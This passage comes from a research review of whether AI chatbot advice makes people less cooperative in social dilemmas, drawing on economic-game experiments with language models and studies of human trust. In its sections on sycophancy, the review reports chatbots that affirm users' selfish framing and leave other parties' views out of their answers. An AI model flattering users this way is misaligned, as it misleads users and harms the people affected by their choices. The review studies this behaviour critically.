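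It is also unclear whether a machine provides as good an excuse as a person. Leib and colleagues set out three possibilities before running their study. Human advice might be more influential because it comes from a member of the community whose norms are at stake. AI advice might be more influential because the system has learned from many people's writing, and so could better reflect what most of them think. Or people might find both equally useful as justification and equally easy to blame. The study's results favoured the third possibility, since advice to lie had about the same effect from either source.

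If neither the machine nor its reasoning is essential, AI could still make the problem worse by making advice easy to get. This is the conclusion that Krügel and colleagues draw. It is embarrassing to ask a friend for permission to shirk, and the friend may refuse. A chatbot is available in private at any hour, and a user who dislikes its first answer can ask again. Suppose that a chatbot recommends the selfish option only 20% of the time, and that each answer is independent of the others. The chance of getting at least one selfish recommendation in *n* attempts is

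1 − 0.8ⁿ

which is 20% for one attempt, 49% for three and 67% for five. A system that usually recommends cooperating could thus still supply an excuse to most people who keep asking for one.

The main weakness of this account is that it combines two motives, wanting relief from a hard decision and wanting an excuse to be selfish. People who want relief should be receptive to advice in either direction. Krügel and colleagues found this pattern when they asked people whether it would be right to sacrifice one life to save five, a question on which participants had nothing to gain from either answer. If people want an excuse, only selfish advice should influence them, which is closer to what Leib and colleagues found, as advice to be honest had no detectable effect. Many social dilemmas are not hard decisions. A flatmate who would rather not clean may feel no anguish about the choice, only some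 reluctance to look lazy, so wanting an excuse seems the more relevant motive there.

### Chatbots excuse people by agreeing with them

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, emphasise who determines the content of the advice. They studied social sycophancy, a system's tendency to affirm a user's actions, perspective and self-image, which is broader than agreeing with what the user writes. If a user says they think they did something wrong, a chatbot can reply that they did what was right for them, which contradicts their statement but still tells them what they hoped to hear.

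In a social dilemma, this account starts with a person who would like to keep the money and describes the situation in a way that favours doing so. They might mention that the others are better off, or that nobody thanked them last time. The chatbot's reply reflects that wish and adds reasons to support it. The person's wish therefore shapes the advice, whereas the concern is that AI advice leads a cooperative person to defect.

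Cheng and colleagues give a psychological reason why this should work. People like to think of themselves as generous and honourable, and affirmation lets them do so without changing anything. In their experiments, people who received affirming responses felt more in the right, were less willing to make amends, and trusted the system more. On this view, trust comes from being agreed with and need not depend much on how well the system reasons.

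Participants nevertheless described the agreeing system as objective, fair and free from bias about as often as other participants described a disagreeing system that way. This could make a chatbot's support more useful as a defence than a friend's, because people know that friends take sides. The chatbot can seem impartial even if it agrees with nearly everyone.

The agreeing system was also less likely to mention the other person in the conflict or to consider that person's point of view. This resembles the unclicked button in the dictator game, because the user can think about the other person at any time but nothing in the conversation prompts them to. Cheng and colleagues found this difference in an exploratory analysis of the system's responses, and present it only as a possible explanation for the reduced willingness to make amends.

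They also expect the tendency to reinforce itself. Developers train chatbots partly on users' ratings, and users rate affirming responses more highly. Companies have little commercial reason to correct this, because people are more likely to return to a system that agrees with them. This process does not depend on reasoning ability, although a more capable system could presumably write a better defence of whatever the user wants.

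If advice follows the user's wishes, as this account holds, it should also support generous users in being generous. Suppose that half the players in a public goods game plan to contribute 80 points and the other half plan to contribute 20, for an average of 50. If agreeable advice pushes each group 10 points further in its own direction, they contribute 90 and 10, and the average is still 50. Comparing only averages would show no effect, even though the advice changed every player's contribution.

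In practice, the agreement may favour keeping the money over being generous. People who plan to be generous need less reassurance, so they may not ask. Many users also want both the money and a clear conscience, so the answer that pleases them most is probably that keeping the money is fine.

Cheng and colleagues asked people about conflicts in which someone had already acted, so the chatbot had a definite action to affirm. A person who asks before deciding may give it less to agree with. *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* cites research showing that human advice also often follows the advice seeker's opinion. The account therefore holds only if chatbots agree more readily than people do, or if people consult chatbots more often.

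### People have mostly made up their minds

The donation experiment by Maier, Wong and colleagues also suggests that advice may barely matter. Advice had no significant effect on donations, and the amount people said they would give before the conversation strongly predicted the amount they gave.

Some independent evidence suggests that people bring stable preferences to such decisions. Li and Shirado cite a study by Peysakhovich, Nowak and Rand, which found that people tend to behave consistently across different cooperation games, and that their choices correlate with how they act outside the laboratory. If someone's willingness to share reflects years of habit and conviction, a chatbot would have to be very persuasive to change it in a few minutes.

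Maier and colleagues also asked ChatGPT-5.5 directly how it would divide the prize, and it gave everything to charity. In conversation with participants, it suggested much smaller donations, close to those that human advisers suggested. They conclude that the system had accommodated the users' perspective. This resembles sycophancy but is milder and has a different consequence. An adviser that moves towards the user's existing plan gives the user little reason to abandon it.

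If the adviser mostly recommends something close to what people already intend, their not changing their minds doesn't show that their preferences are settled, because the advice barely challenged them. A stronger test would assign the advice at random, so that some people who planned to donate £50 heard a case for donating nothing. Participants had also named an amount before the conversation, and some may have wanted to be consistent with it.

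The wiggle-room experiments are a more serious challenge, because fair choices fell by half when dictators could avoid one piece of information. That would not have happened if people had fixed preferences about who gets what. A defender can reply that advice is a much weaker influence than ignorance. Donors in Maier and colleagues' experiment knew exactly where each pound would go, both before and after the conversation, and an argument may not be enough to make a consequence they can see feel acceptable.

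It may also be that only some people have settled preferences. Fahrenwaldt, tho Pesch and colleagues (2024), in *What's moral wiggle room?*, propose that susceptibility to excuses depends jointly on how much people care about others and about their image. People indifferent to both will defect without an excuse, and people who care deeply about the group will contribute even when offered one. Advice would then matter mainly to people in between, who want the money but would feel or look bad taking it.

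The settled-preferences account is only about behaviour, so it would survive evidence that advice eases people's guilt about choices they would have made anyway.

### What each account predicts

The table shows what each account implies for five experimental comparisons. Some entries are interpretations, because the researchers did not make a prediction for every case. For example, Li and Shirado did not discuss prosocial advice from a trusted system, but if people follow good reasoning, they should follow it whether it favours cooperation or not.

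| Comparison | Li and Shirado's concern | Any advice excuses | Agreement excuses | Preferences are settled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selfish advice with reasons or without | Reasons make it more effective | Little difference | Reasons help if they support what the user wants | No difference |
| Selfish advice from an AI or a human | AI has more effect if it seems more capable | Little difference | Whichever agrees more has more effect | No difference |
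| Selfish or prosocial advice | Both work if equally well argued | Selfish advice has more effect | Advice that matches the user's wish has more effect | Neither has much effect |
| Ordinary AI advice or none | Less cooperation if the AI recommends defecting | Less cooperation if selfish advice is easy to get | Choices spread apart, and the average may not move | No difference |
| User already tempted or not | Even untempted users may defect | Tempted users defect more, and others change little | Tempted users hear a case for defecting, and others hear support for cooperating | Neither group changes |

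If both versions of the advice recommend the same thing, the first comparison most clearly separates the concern from the view that any advice will do. The fourth is the least informative, because a finding of no average difference would fit both settled preferences and a chatbot that made generous people more generous and selfish people more selfish. Researchers can tell these apart by checking whether the spread of contributions has increased, or by recording beforehand what each person plans to do.

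Comparing an AI adviser with a human one is informative only if both give the same advice. Babin and Chauhan (2024), in *Chatbot or Humanaut?*, found that people behaved more prosocially after human advice than after AI advice in three games, including a public goods game and a dictator game. They mention moral wiggle room as one possible explanation. But the human advice referred more to norms, while the AI advice offered more reasoning and dwelt on risk, so either the source or the content could have produced the result. A preference for human norms over machine reasoning would also fit poorly with the concern that people trust AI advice because it seems rational.

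Several of the accounts can be true at once. An agreeable chatbot is a convenient source of excuses, so the second and third columns of predictions differ mainly on what happens when users get selfish advice they did not want. If such advice still makes people defect, the chatbot's agreement with the user cannot be the whole explanation. Reasoning could also matter later than the concern describes. A user may need no argument to keep the money, but may want a good one when the flatmates ask why.

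The settled-preferences account conflicts with the other accounts only if it applies to nearly everyone. If 90% of players ignore selfish advice and the other 10% contribute 50 points less because of it, the average contribution falls by 5 points. An experiment with two groups of 150 people would usually fail to detect that fall if individual contributions have a standard deviation of 40 points, because the difference between the group averages would have a standard error of about 4.6 points. Researchers would be more likely to detect an effect if they recruited people who were already tempted to defect but had not yet decided to.

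## Whether AI systems advise people not to cooperate

Li and Shirado's concern starts with AI systems advising people to defect. Most of the relevant experiments don't test this, because they have language models play economic games for points rather than give advice. In these games, reasoning made many models from 2024 and 2025 play more selfishly. The few studies that ask models what a person should do are more reassuring, but they mostly use other kinds of dilemma.

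### Li and Shirado's three experiments

In the first experiment, Li and Shirado had GPT-4o play one round of the four-player public goods game, 100 times in each condition. It contributed in 96% of runs when it answered straight away, but in only 33% when prompted to write out 15 reasoning steps first. Cooperation was already about 60% lower at five or six steps, and more steps made little difference. Having the model review and revise its first answer lowered cooperation by 57.7%.

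The second experiment tested five pairs of models on six games. The two models in each pair came from the same developer, but only one reasoned before answering. The table shows results from the three cooperation games, with 100 runs for each model. The first number in each cell is for the model without reasoning and the second is for the model with it.

| Models | Public goods game, runs with cooperation | Prisoner's dilemma, runs with cooperation | Dictator game, average points given |
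|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o / o1 | 96 / 20 | 95 / 16 | 50 / 42 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash / Flash Thinking | 100 / 2 | 96 / 3 | 47 / 30 |
| DeepSeek-V3 / R1 | 23 / 0 | 3 / 0 | 49 / 28 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, extended thinking off / on | 99 / 93 | 100 / 96 | 41 / 32 |
| Qwen3-30B, extended thinking off / on | 64 / 0 | 100 / 0 | 50 / 10 |

The reasoning model cooperated less in every pair, but reasoning did not always lead to defection and was not required for it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended thinking still contributed in 93 of 100 public goods games. DeepSeek-V3, which has no reasoning mode in this comparison, defected in 77 of its public goods games and 97 of its prisoner's dilemmas.

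Differences between separately released models, such as GPT-4o and o1, may also reflect developer changes other than reasoning. The Claude and Qwen pairs isolate the effect of reasoning better, because each pair is one model with its reasoning mode off and then on. In the public goods game, turning reasoning on reduced the number of cooperative runs by six for Claude and from 64 to zero for Qwen. The effect of reasoning seems to depend heavily on the model, presumably because of how its developer trained it.

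The dictator game suggests that the reasoning models weren't purely selfish. A player who cares only about points gives the partner nothing, but o1 gave 42 points on average and kept everything in only 16% of runs. It may have defected in the group game partly because it predicted that others would defect. An adviser that reasoned this way would warn the user that the other players might defect, rather than tell the user to be greedy.

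The answer format could also have influenced the results. In the prisoner's dilemma and the public goods game, Option A always meant cooperating and Option B always meant defecting. Li and Shirado recommend randomising the order in future. *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements* (Oh and Demberg, 2025) found that models' judgements can change when researchers relabel "Case 1" and "Case 2" as "(A)" and "(B)". However, a preference for Option B can't explain the result of the dictator game, where models named an amount and the reasoning models still gave less.

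Reasoning had mixed effects on punishment. When one player took points from another, o1 spent points to punish the taker in 59 runs, while GPT-4o did so in 98. DeepSeek-R1 and Claude with extended thinking punished the taker every time, slightly more often than their counterparts without reasoning.

In the third experiment, groups of four played the public goods game for ten rounds, with everyone's earlier choices visible. Groups of only GPT-4o players earned an average of 3,932 points, compared with 740 for groups of only o1 players. Mixed groups earned less the more o1 players they had, though o1 tended to earn more than GPT-4o in the early rounds because it kept its own points while sharing in GPT-4o's contributions.

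According to publicity for the study, reasoning models dragged down the non-reasoning models in their groups by 81%. That number matches the gap between the all-o1 groups (740) and the all-GPT-4o groups (3,932). Neither kind of group mixed the two types of model, so comparing them can't show how much one type harmed the other. In groups with two o1 and two GPT-4o models, cooperation started at 57.5% and settled below 50%.

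The 81% also makes the difference in final earnings sound larger than it was, because it compares only what the groups gained by cooperating. Four players who never contribute keep 400 points a round, or 4,000 over ten rounds, so the o1 groups' total of 740 must exclude the points that players received at the start of each round. With those points included, the GPT-4o groups earned 7,932 points and the o1 groups earned 4,740, which is 40% less.

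### Free-riding in a game with rewards and punishments

Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Corrupted by Reasoning*, found a similar divide in a longer game. Seven agents played 15 rounds, starting each round with 20 tokens. They first chose to join either a group whose members could reward and punish each other or a group without sanctions, then decided how much to contribute. The experimenters multiplied each group's contributions by 1.6 and split the total among its members. If all seven agents join the same group, a contributor gets back only 0.23 tokens for each token given, compared with half a point per point in Li and Shirado's game, which makes defecting even more tempting.

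| Model | Average contribution, out of 20 tokens | Share of contributions of 5 tokens or fewer |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 18.7 | 0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 14.9 | 0% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 14.3 | 0% |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 0% |
| o3-mini, high reasoning effort | 12.6 | 30% |
| o3-mini, medium effort | 11.1 | 0% |
| o3-mini, low effort | 9.3 | 7% |
| o1-preview | 9.2 | 51% |
| o1-mini | 5.4 | 69% |

The four ordinary models contributed more than any of the reasoning models. Llama-3.3-70B contributed slightly more than the 18.3 tokens that people averaged in the experiment that inspired this one. But o3-mini contributed more at higher reasoning effort, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that more reasoning means less cooperation.

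The result for high effort comes from a single run. Although the group in that run contributed, its agents earned an average of 37 tokens per round, less than the 40 they would have had if nobody had contributed, rewarded or punished. Only punishment can bring the average below 40 in this game, because it takes one token from the punisher and three from the target.

Some of the ordinary models' large contributions may have come from poor arithmetic. In one round, Llama-3.3-70B wrote that contributing all 20 tokens would raise the project's earnings and therefore its own payoff. A contributor gets back less than a quarter of each token, so this can be true only if the contribution changes how the others behave. Llama also gave influencing the others as a reason. By contrast, o1-mini worked out that in a group without sanctions, contributing nothing would "maximize my own payoff". A model that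 corrects Llama's mistake will contribute less even if its aims have not changed.

The kind of game also affected the models' choices. DeepSeek-V3 gave 72% of its tokens here, although it had defected in most of Li and Shirado's single-round games. The prompts in both studies let the model decide what to aim for.

### What newer models do

Experiments on newer models suggest that reasoning no longer separates models that cooperate from those that don't. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested models in four single-round social dilemmas. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and a non-reasoning Qwen3 model defected almost every time, as did Gemini 3 Flash with or without reasoning. Only the much older GPT-4o often cooperated. Tewolde and colleagues speculate that developers now train even non-reasoning models on text that reasoning models wrote.

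However, the prompts told every model to maximise its own points, which in a single-round public goods game means defecting. The results are therefore weak evidence of what the models would recommend to someone who had not asked for the most profitable option. GPT-4o contributed in 96% of Li and Shirado's games but kept its tokens in about 80% of Tewolde and colleagues' public goods games. The instruction may partly explain the difference, but Tewolde and colleagues also had GPT-4o reason before answering, which had lowered its cooperation to about a third in Li and Shirado's experiment.

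The models cooperated much more when cooperating could benefit them. Tewolde and colleagues had them play the games repeatedly with the same partners, with an 80% chance of another round after each one. On a scale where 0% is what players earn if everyone defects and 100% is what they earn if everyone cooperates, average earnings rose from 7% to 59%. The models still mostly justified their choices by their own payoff. As in the earlier calculation for the four-player game, a selfish player can have good reason to contribute if another round is likely enough.

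Telling a model one fact about the other player can also reverse its choice. In *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026) had nine models play a single-round prisoner's dilemma, and all except GPT-4o defected essentially every time. When told that the other player's decision-making was 100% similar to their own, six of the nine cooperated in every run. The argument for cooperating is that two players who reason alike will probably make the same choice, and both do better if they both cooperate than if they both defect.

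Not all models followed this argument. GPT-5.4 mini defected at every level of similarity, while Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated in 70% of runs at 80% similarity and in none at 100%. Each setting had only ten runs, but many of the differences were between never and always cooperating. If models' advice matched their own choices, one might advise a person to contribute and another to keep the money, because the models made different assumptions about how other people decide.

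*Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation* (de Melo, Feng and colleagues, October 2026) found no general decline in cooperation from older to newer models. Over 20 rounds of the prisoner's dilemma, Claude 4.6 Sonnet cooperated 57% of the time, GPT-5.2 54% and Gemini 3 52%. The three older models, which did not reason before answering, ranged from 43% for GPT-4o to 57% for Claude 3.5.

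The newer models' cooperation varied widely around these averages, depending on the other player, a computer program with a fixed strategy. They cooperated 91% of the time with a generous program but only 18% of the time with one that cooperated just often enough to exploit them. In the last round with a generous program, Claude 4.6 always cooperated, GPT-5.2 always defected, and Gemini 3's choice depended on the program's reputation and displayed emotions. GPT-5.2 acted as a selfish player would in a known last round, whereas Claude 4.6 gave up points by cooperating.

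De Melo and colleagues also tested whether the models understood the payoffs with a harmony game, in which cooperating is best for both the individual and the pair. The newer models always cooperated, but the older ones did so only about 60% of the time. This is another sign that the older models' cooperation was not simply generosity, since they often failed to cooperate even when it was in their own interest.

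The study can't isolate the effect of reasoning by comparing older and newer models, because the generations also differ in training data and safety training. In addition, the newer models had to explain every decision, while the older models didn't have to in their main runs, and asking for an explanation can change a model's choice.

Some models cooperate more than people do. In *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* (2026), people cooperated in 56% of decisions when they kept the same partner and 29% when partners changed. Qwen cooperated every time in both conditions, and Gemma and Falcon cooperated more than 87% of the time. But Phi cooperated in only 28% of decisions with a fixed partner. This study and the one by de Melo and colleagues both used repeated games, so they don't contradict the finding that newer models defect in a single round when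 told to maximise their points.

### When reasoning makes models more honest

In a study of honesty, reasoning had the opposite effect. *Think Before You Lie* (Yuan, Ghandeharioun and colleagues, 2026) gave models everyday dilemmas written in the first person and asked them to choose between an honest and a deceptive option. In one example, a manager praises the user for a teammate's analysis, and correcting the manager means losing a raise. The researchers varied the raise from $1,000 to $100,000.

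Researchers measured the probability a model assigned to each option, immediately and after reasoning. Without reasoning, the honest option was the more likely answer in about 80% of cases, though honesty tended to become less likely as it required a greater sacrifice. Reasoning made honest recommendations more likely in several families of models, and longer reasoning generally strengthened the effect.

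Both this study and Li and Shirado's tested Qwen3 models with 30 billion parameters. With reasoning, the models stopped cooperating in the public goods game and the prisoner's dilemma, but became more likely to recommend honesty. The versions and methods differed somewhat, but this is still good evidence that reasoning doesn't make a model more selfish in every task.

Yuan and colleagues suggest that reasoning makes models more likely to recommend honesty because deceptive answers are less stable. When they rephrased a dilemma, generated a new answer or added random noise to the model's internal calculations, deceptive recommendations often became honest, but honest ones seldom became deceptive. In their view, reasoning gives an unstable answer more opportunities to change, even if it doesn't produce a decisive argument for telling the truth.

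The recommendation was often hard to predict from the written reasoning. Yuan and colleagues took reasoning produced by Gemma 27B, removed the final decision, and had Gemini 3 Flash predict it. The predictions were about 97% accurate when Gemma had recommended honesty, but only 53% accurate, close to chance, when it had recommended deception. Much of the reasoning read like a balanced list of pros and cons. Selfish recommendations therefore don't always follow from a strong case for selfishness, although a chatbot could still defend them persuasively in its reply to the user.

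The earlier calculation of how asking again raises the chance of selfish advice assumed that every answer was independent. If a model nearly always repeats an honest recommendation, users who keep asking the same question until they hear what they want will succeed much less often. They may have more success if they change the facts of the story.

Reasoning may have had opposite effects on honesty and cooperation for several reasons. Taking credit for a colleague's work breaks a widely accepted rule, whereas there is no such obvious rule about contributing to a pot shared with anonymous players. Yuan and colleagues also used realistic situations and asked for a recommendation, while Li and Shirado described an abstract game and asked for a move. Comparing the two studies can't show which of these differences was responsible.

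### How playing differs from advising

Li and Shirado told the model that it was taking part in a game and ended their prompts by asking, "Which option do you choose?" No user stood to gain or lose anything. But an adviser has to consider what the person wants and how much they care about the others, so a model's advice could be more or less cooperative than its own choice. A model trained to be helpful might put the user's earnings first, even if it would have contributed when playing for itself. Or it might recommend a fair choice because its developer trained it to give responsible advice.

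Researchers have occasionally asked models for advice in economic games. *GPT-3.5 altruistic advice is sensitive to reciprocal concerns but not to strategic risk* compares the model's advice on how much a person should send to someone else in the dictator game and the ultimatum game. In the ultimatum game, the recipient can reject the offer and leave both with nothing, so even a selfish sender has reason to be generous. GPT-3.5 gave altruistic advice that took account of an earlier gift from the recipient but not of the risk of rejection. This is direct evidence of prosocial advice, but from a model that is now several generations old.

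Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025), in *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making*, asked a range of models to emulate or advise on people's decisions in 22 realistic dilemmas, some of which set self-interest against the greater good. An earlier version of the paper, *Large Language Models Amplify Human Biases in Moral Decision-Making*, reports that models were more altruistic in these cases than a representative sample of 285 Americans. According to 404 Media, people chose the altruistic option around half the time in questions about helping others, such as whether to stay in a job that they hate but that helps many people.

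These dilemmas are much closer to what people ask chatbots than a game with 100 points is. But predicting what a person would do and advising them what to do are different tasks, so the overall result doesn't measure advice alone. The survey participants also gave up nothing by choosing the altruistic option. If this made them look more altruistic than they are, the models' advice would be even more generous compared with how people actually behave.

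Advice can discourage cooperation without being selfish. *Chatbot or Humanaut?*, which found that AI advice focused on risk, included a stag hunt as well as a public goods game. In a stag hunt, two players earn 100 tokens each if both choose Blue. A player who chooses Yellow always earns 50, and a player who chooses Blue alone earns nothing. Choosing Blue therefore earns more on average if the other player is more than 50% likely to choose it too. Advice that emphasises the risk of earning nothing may persuade someone to choose Yellow, even though they would gladly cooperate and would probably earn more by doing so.

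Chatbots also judge other people's conduct for their users. In *How large language models judge and influence human cooperation*, Santos (2025) gave 21 models examples of people who cooperated or refused to. The models largely agreed on how to judge cooperation with someone who had a good reputation, but their judgements varied when that person had a bad one. A user who asks whether to help a flatmate who never helps anyone may therefore get different answers from different chatbots. In simulations of populations that adopted the models' judgements, these differences significantly affected how common cooperation was.

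### How goals, wording and conversation change the answer

Even when a model plays a game itself instead of giving advice, the goal in its prompt can matter more than whether it reasons. Li, Sedoc and Sundararajan (2025) tested this in *Reasoning and the Trusting Behavior of DeepSeek and GPT* with ten rounds of a trust game. The model started each round with $10 and could send any part of it to a receiver, a program that got three times that amount and always returned a fixed share. The researchers told the model to be helpful, to maximise profit or to seek risk.

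The table shows what three reasoning models earned when the receiver returned everything, as a percentage of the $300 they could have earned by sending the full $10 every time.

| Model | Told to maximise profit | Told to be helpful |
|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | 33% | 79% |
| o3-mini | 40% | 96% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 75% | 90% |

All three models earned more when told to be helpful than when told to maximise profit. For o1-mini, 33% of the maximum is $100, which is what a player earns by sending nothing for ten rounds. Its reasoning treated the game as a single round in which the receiver would keep everything. DeepSeek-R1's reasoning included the option of sending a small amount first to see whether the receiver would return any. Someone who asks such a model how to make the most money could get selfish advice that also loses them money.

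Assigning a role can have a similar effect. Phelps (2025) assigned GPT-3.5 different characters in the prisoner's dilemma and the dictator game. The model cooperated most as an altruistic or cooperative character, least as a selfish or competitive one, and at a level in between when it was assigned no such attitude. Users rarely assign a chatbot a character, but the wording of their questions can reveal their own attitude. Someone in a dispute over a shared kitchen could ask "How do I avoid being taken advantage of?" or "What would be fair to everyone?", and a chatbot may infer a different aim from each.

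The way a yes-or-no question is phrased can also change the advice. The earlier version of the paper by Cheung and colleagues reports that most models tended to answer "no" in moral dilemmas, even when the physical action remained the same. If this tendency extends to social dilemmas, "Should I contribute?" would produce more selfish advice than "Should I keep the money?" The models also usually endorsed inaction over action. That might favour keeping the money in a public goods game, but for the person with the unpleasant but useful job, doing nothing means staying in it and helping others.

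Researchers could test this concern by asking a model for advice on the same social dilemma with its reasoning on and off, and also having it make the choice itself. None of these studies did all of this. *Think Before You Lie* came closest by comparing recommendations before and after reasoning, but its dilemmas were about honesty. Without such a test, Li and Shirado's finding that reasoning models defect is weak evidence that these models would advise people to defect.

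Most of these experiments also record one answer to one prompt, while users can object to a chatbot's answer or add details that favour their side. In the donation experiment described earlier, ChatGPT-5.5 suggested far smaller donations in conversation than when asked directly. A chatbot might also, for example, tell someone to take their turn cleaning the kitchen, then agree that they can skip it after hearing that the flatmates never say thank you. An experiment that recorded only the first answer would count this as advice to cooperate, even though the chatbot later excused the user from cleaning.

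## Whether people follow AI advice more when it seems capable or well reasoned

An AI adviser can seem capable for several reasons, and experiments on trust in AI often don't separate them. The table lists four distinct cues that could make someone more willing to follow advice.

| Cue | What the person knows or sees | How to vary it alone |
|---|---|---|
| AI label | That the advice comes from an AI system | Attribute the same text to an AI or to a human |
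| Known accuracy | How often the adviser has been right | Give the same advice with different track records |
| Fluent argument | Well-written reasons for the recommendation | Give the same recommendation with or without reasons |
| Visible reasoning steps | The intermediate text a model writes before it answers | Give the same answer and reasons, with the steps shown or hidden |

Li and Shirado's concern is mostly about arguments and visible reasoning, but many of the experiments vary only the label.

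### The experiment cited for the concern

Li and Shirado cite *Trust and reliance on AI*, an incentivised experiment by Klingbeil, Grützner and Schreck (2024), as evidence that people trust AI systems too much. The same team described the design in an earlier account, *Overtrust in Algorithms* (2023). Participants play several rounds of a modified trust game, with a new partner each time. The sender either keeps a sum of money or gives all of it to the receiver, who gets triple the amount. The receiver then keeps everything or returns half.

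In one round, the sender also gets a recommendation based on the receiver's past decisions. The researchers told senders it came from either an expert or an AI system. They also asked senders for their intuitions, and had a control group play without advice to see what most people would do with the same information. The researchers took it as a sign of overtrust if senders followed advice that went against these intuitions.

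Suppose a sender can keep 10 points or send them to a receiver. Sending turns them into 30, and the receiver returns either half or nothing. If the receiver returns half with probability *p*, sending earns the sender 15*p* points on average, which is more than 10 only if *p* is above 2/3. Now suppose the receiver has nearly always returned half, but the AI system recommends keeping the points. A sender who follows this advice probably ends up with 5 fewer points, and the receiver with 15 fewer.

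Klingbeil and colleagues found that merely knowing an AI had produced the advice led people to follow it even when it contradicted the available information and their own assessment. Following it often left them worse off and also had undesirable effects on third parties. Voorter (2026) reports in *Preferences for ChatGPT vs. Human Advisers* that participants followed ChatGPT's advice more often than human advice, and even preferred it to an expert's.

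This game is closer to a social dilemma than most tasks in research on advice, because keeping the money is uncooperative and leaves the pair with less money overall. But the advice is a prediction of what the receiver will do, so a sender could believe that a computer is better at predicting this from past decisions without accepting any argument for selfishness.

The comparison also varied the source of the advice, not how well the source seemed to reason. The results therefore support the claim that people can rely too much on advice because it comes from an AI, but they don't show that better reasoning would make people rely on it more. In 2023 the team listed perceived competence among the factors it planned to vary.

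Voorter's own study, a bachelor's thesis, did not find the effect of the label. It used a simplified version of the game, in which 71 people, nearly all young students, saw a summary of the other player's last three moves. Each participant made 16 decisions with advice attributed to ChatGPT and 16 with advice attributed to another participant. They followed the advice an estimated 41% to 42% of the time, or about equally often for both sources, and time pressure made no difference. The sample was smaller than the 104 people required by Voorter's power analysis, and the human adviser was a fellow participant rather than an expert. The study is weak evidence against the original result, but it suggests that the effect may depend on details of the experiment.

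### What the AI label does

In other kinds of decision, the label sometimes makes people less receptive. Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch (2026), in *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice*, used dilemmas from The Ethicist, a New York Times advice column. They compared the columnist's replies with replies by GPT-4, an OpenAI model, which they had prompted with one example of the columnist's writing. The 642 participants were in three groups:

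| What participants saw | Question | Share choosing the AI |
|---|---|---|
| Only the dilemma | Would you prefer advice from a human expert or an AI? | 27.4% |
| Both replies, with their sources | Which advice is more useful? | 46.8% |
| Both replies, without their sources | Which advice is more useful? | 53.7% |

The last two groups read the same text and answered the same question, so naming the sources made people about 7 percentage points less likely to choose the AI's reply. The larger difference between the first two groups is harder to interpret. Seeing good advice may have reduced people's reluctance, but Meincke and colleagues acknowledge that the question also changed from whom people would ask to which reply was more useful. None of the participants had to act on the advice.

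In four of the 20 dilemmas, people preferred the AI's advice less after reading it. Meincke and colleagues noticed that in these cases the columnist gave clear instructions, whereas the AI's advice was more abstract. Some people may therefore value a definite answer more than careful discussion, though this is based only on an observation about four dilemmas.

Investors also seem to discount AI forecasts. The University of Auckland's *Do investors trust AI for stock market predictions?* (2024) describes a study by Gertjan Verdickt and Francesco Stradi in which 3,600 Americans saw stock market forecasts from human analysts, AI systems or both. Participants preferred human expertise, although women, Democrats and people who knew more about AI responded more to the AI forecasts.

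*Human Trust in AI* (Irlenbusch, 2026), a survey of experimental economics, concludes that people don't generally distrust algorithms or defer to them. Listeners valued AI-generated music as much as human music until they learned that an AI had made it. On a truck-sharing platform, drivers responded 11% less often when a voice chatbot said at the start that it was an AI. But when Leib and colleagues tested advice to lie about a die roll, telling people that an AI had written it made little difference. Irlenbusch argues that the label's meaning depends on the task and the stakes. An AI might seem well suited to predicting a stranger's behaviour but badly suited to deciding what is fair, and a social dilemma involves both.

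### Influence without any advice

An AI system can also affect a choice without recommending anything. Naito and Shirado tested this in *Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider* (2026), using a version of Newcomb's paradox, a classic problem in decision theory. Shirado also co-wrote the paper that raised the concern about selfish advice.

Participants could take both boxes or only Box B. Box A always contained $1. The researchers told participants that Box B contained $3 if an AI system had predicted they would take only that box, and nothing if it had predicted they would take both. The contents were already fixed when participants chose, so taking both boxes always paid $1 more than taking only Box B. No AI actually made predictions, and the researchers gave no information about the supposed system's accuracy.

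In the first study, 41% of participants took only Box B when they believed an AI had predicted their choice, compared with 26% when a random wheel decided its contents. In a larger second study, the shares were 42% to 45% with the AI and 15.3% with a random process. Many people therefore gave up a guaranteed dollar because of an AI prediction they had not seen.

Taking only Box B can make sense to someone who treats their own decision as evidence of what the AI predicted. If they believe the AI is right with probability *q*, they expect 3*q* dollars from taking only Box B and 1 + 3(1 − *q*) from taking both, so taking only Box B is better when *q* is above 2/3. In the second study, participants rated the AI's accuracy at about 62% on average, slightly below that threshold. Those who took one box and those who took both gave similar ratings, so belief in the AI's accuracy doesn't explain who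 gave up the dollar.

Naito and Shirado suggest that the difference lies in how people reason about their own choices. The same reasoning led several language models to cooperate in the prisoner's dilemma when told that the other player thought as they did. If a chatbot tells a player that most people in the group will defect, the player may similarly let the prediction determine their own choice. Naito and Shirado note that AI predictions could support or undermine cooperation, depending on the behaviour people expect, but they did not test this in a social dilemma.

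Predictions by human experts also had this effect. In hypothetical situations such as a job interview, people chose the equivalent of taking one box in 26.7% of cases when an AI had predicted their behaviour, 36.6% when a human expert had, and 10.6% when nobody had.

### Knowing how accurate the adviser is

Experiments on expertise come closer to testing whether apparent capability matters. Voorter describes one by Pearson and colleagues in which people tended to choose the adviser who seemed more expert, whether human or AI. When both seemed highly expert, people preferred the human. This supports the idea that people are drawn to advisers who seem capable, but capability here means knowledge of a subject, and people may not follow the advice of the adviser they choose.

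Seeing an AI's track record also changes how much people rely on it. Irlenbusch cites forecasting experiments by Filiz and colleagues in which people became more willing to use an algorithm as they learned how well it performed. Ivanova-Stenzel and Tolksdorf similarly found that feedback increased reliance on AI, but seldom removed people's wish to stay in control. In *Dynamics of reliance on algorithmic advice* (Gill, Gillenkirch and colleagues, 2024), people who played rock–paper–scissors with an algorithm's help often underused its recommendations, particularly after early errors.

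However, failures don't always remove an AI's influence. In a later study by Naito and Shirado, participants made the box choice five times and saw the result each time. When the AI always predicted that they would take both boxes, the share who took only Box B fell over the rounds, but it was still 30.6% in the final round, twice the share in the earlier study with a random process.

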